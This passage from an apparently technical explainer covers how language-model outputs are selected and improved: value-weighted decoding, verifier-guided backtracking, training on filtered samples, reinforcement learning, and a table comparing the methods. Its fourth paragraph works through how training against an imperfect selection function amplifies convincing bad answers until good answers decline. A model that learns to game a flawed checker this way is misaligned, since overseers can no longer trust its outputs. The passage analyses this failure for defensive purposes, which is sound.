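If the value is the chance that the model will finish with an allowed answer, "New" has a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and "Mumbai" has 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, which restores the 47%. This applies the resampling formula to one token. The result is only as accurate as the estimated value. If the system estimated the value of "New" at 0.3 instead of 0.1, it would produce "New Delhi" 73% of the time.

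When no exact rule exists, a trained verifier can be used instead, although unlike an exact rule it can miss violations. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) tested this with CodeLlama, a model for writing code. The verifier scores the model's internal representation as the model writes. If the score falls below a cut-off, the system goes back a few tokens and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. This gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of model queries than the usual sampling settings or writing several versions of each block and keeping the best. Going back helps because a mistake may become visible only after a few more tokens.

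### Training the generator

All the methods so far leave the generator's weights unchanged and need extra computation on every input. Training does the extra computation in advance. A simple version samples many answers, keeps those that the selection function accepts, and trains the generator to write answers like them. The training target is the resampled distribution q(y). In the first example, perfect training would raise the share of good draws from 5% to 32%, so one draw would match the quality of an accepted answer that resampling needs about seven draws to find. A second round with the same selection function would raise the share to 81%, and a third to 97%.

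Those figures assume that the selection function accepts every bad answer with the same 10% probability. In practice, some bad answers are especially convincing. Suppose 1% of the original draws are bad answers that always pass, and the selection function accepts 9% of the other bad ones. After three rounds, 77% of draws are good, and 21% are the convincing bad ones. A fourth round lowers the share of good draws, because the convincing bad answers pass more often than the good ones. An engineer therefore needs to check the answers with something that the training didn't use.

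Reinforcement learning also raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward, and it has the same weakness if the reward is wrong. TruthRL, for example, had a lower selective risk than its starting model because training had also improved its answers. Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward changes both the answers and the confidence figures. Xiong and colleagues describe two other methods, SCoRe and S²R, that train a model to revise or check its own work.

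Training can make a rare answer common, whereas resampling needs many draws to find one. But reinforcement learning has to sample a good answer before it can reward it. If the model produces a good answer once in a million attempts, training on a few thousand samples will almost certainly miss it, and an engineer would have to supply examples from elsewhere. Training also changes the model's behaviour on every input, including untested ones, and doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right.

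### Comparison with SelectiveNet and deferral

Engineers can combine these methods, but most systems still need a selection function at the end. Each method changes the mix of answers that reaches the selection function, so the engineer has to set the threshold using the output of the complete system.

| Method | What it acts on | When | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | The classifier's weights and the release decision | In training, then after each prediction | What happens to rejected inputs |
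| Deferral | Who answers the input | Before the system gives its answer | How the expert reaches an answer |
| Resampling | The number of draws and which one the system releases | After each complete answer | The quality of each draw |
| Conformal language modeling | The size and members of a set | After each complete answer | Which members are right |
| New candidates from criticism | The candidate set | After the first round of checking | Wrong answers that the verifier trusts |
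| Step rejection | The next reasoning step | After each step | Bad steps that the gate accepts |
| Triggered action sampling | The next action, or the decision to stop | When the agent loops or declares the task finished | All other actions |
| Constrained decoding | The tokens the model may write | Before each token | Whether an allowed answer is true |
| Training the generator | The probability of every answer | Before use | Any particular answer |
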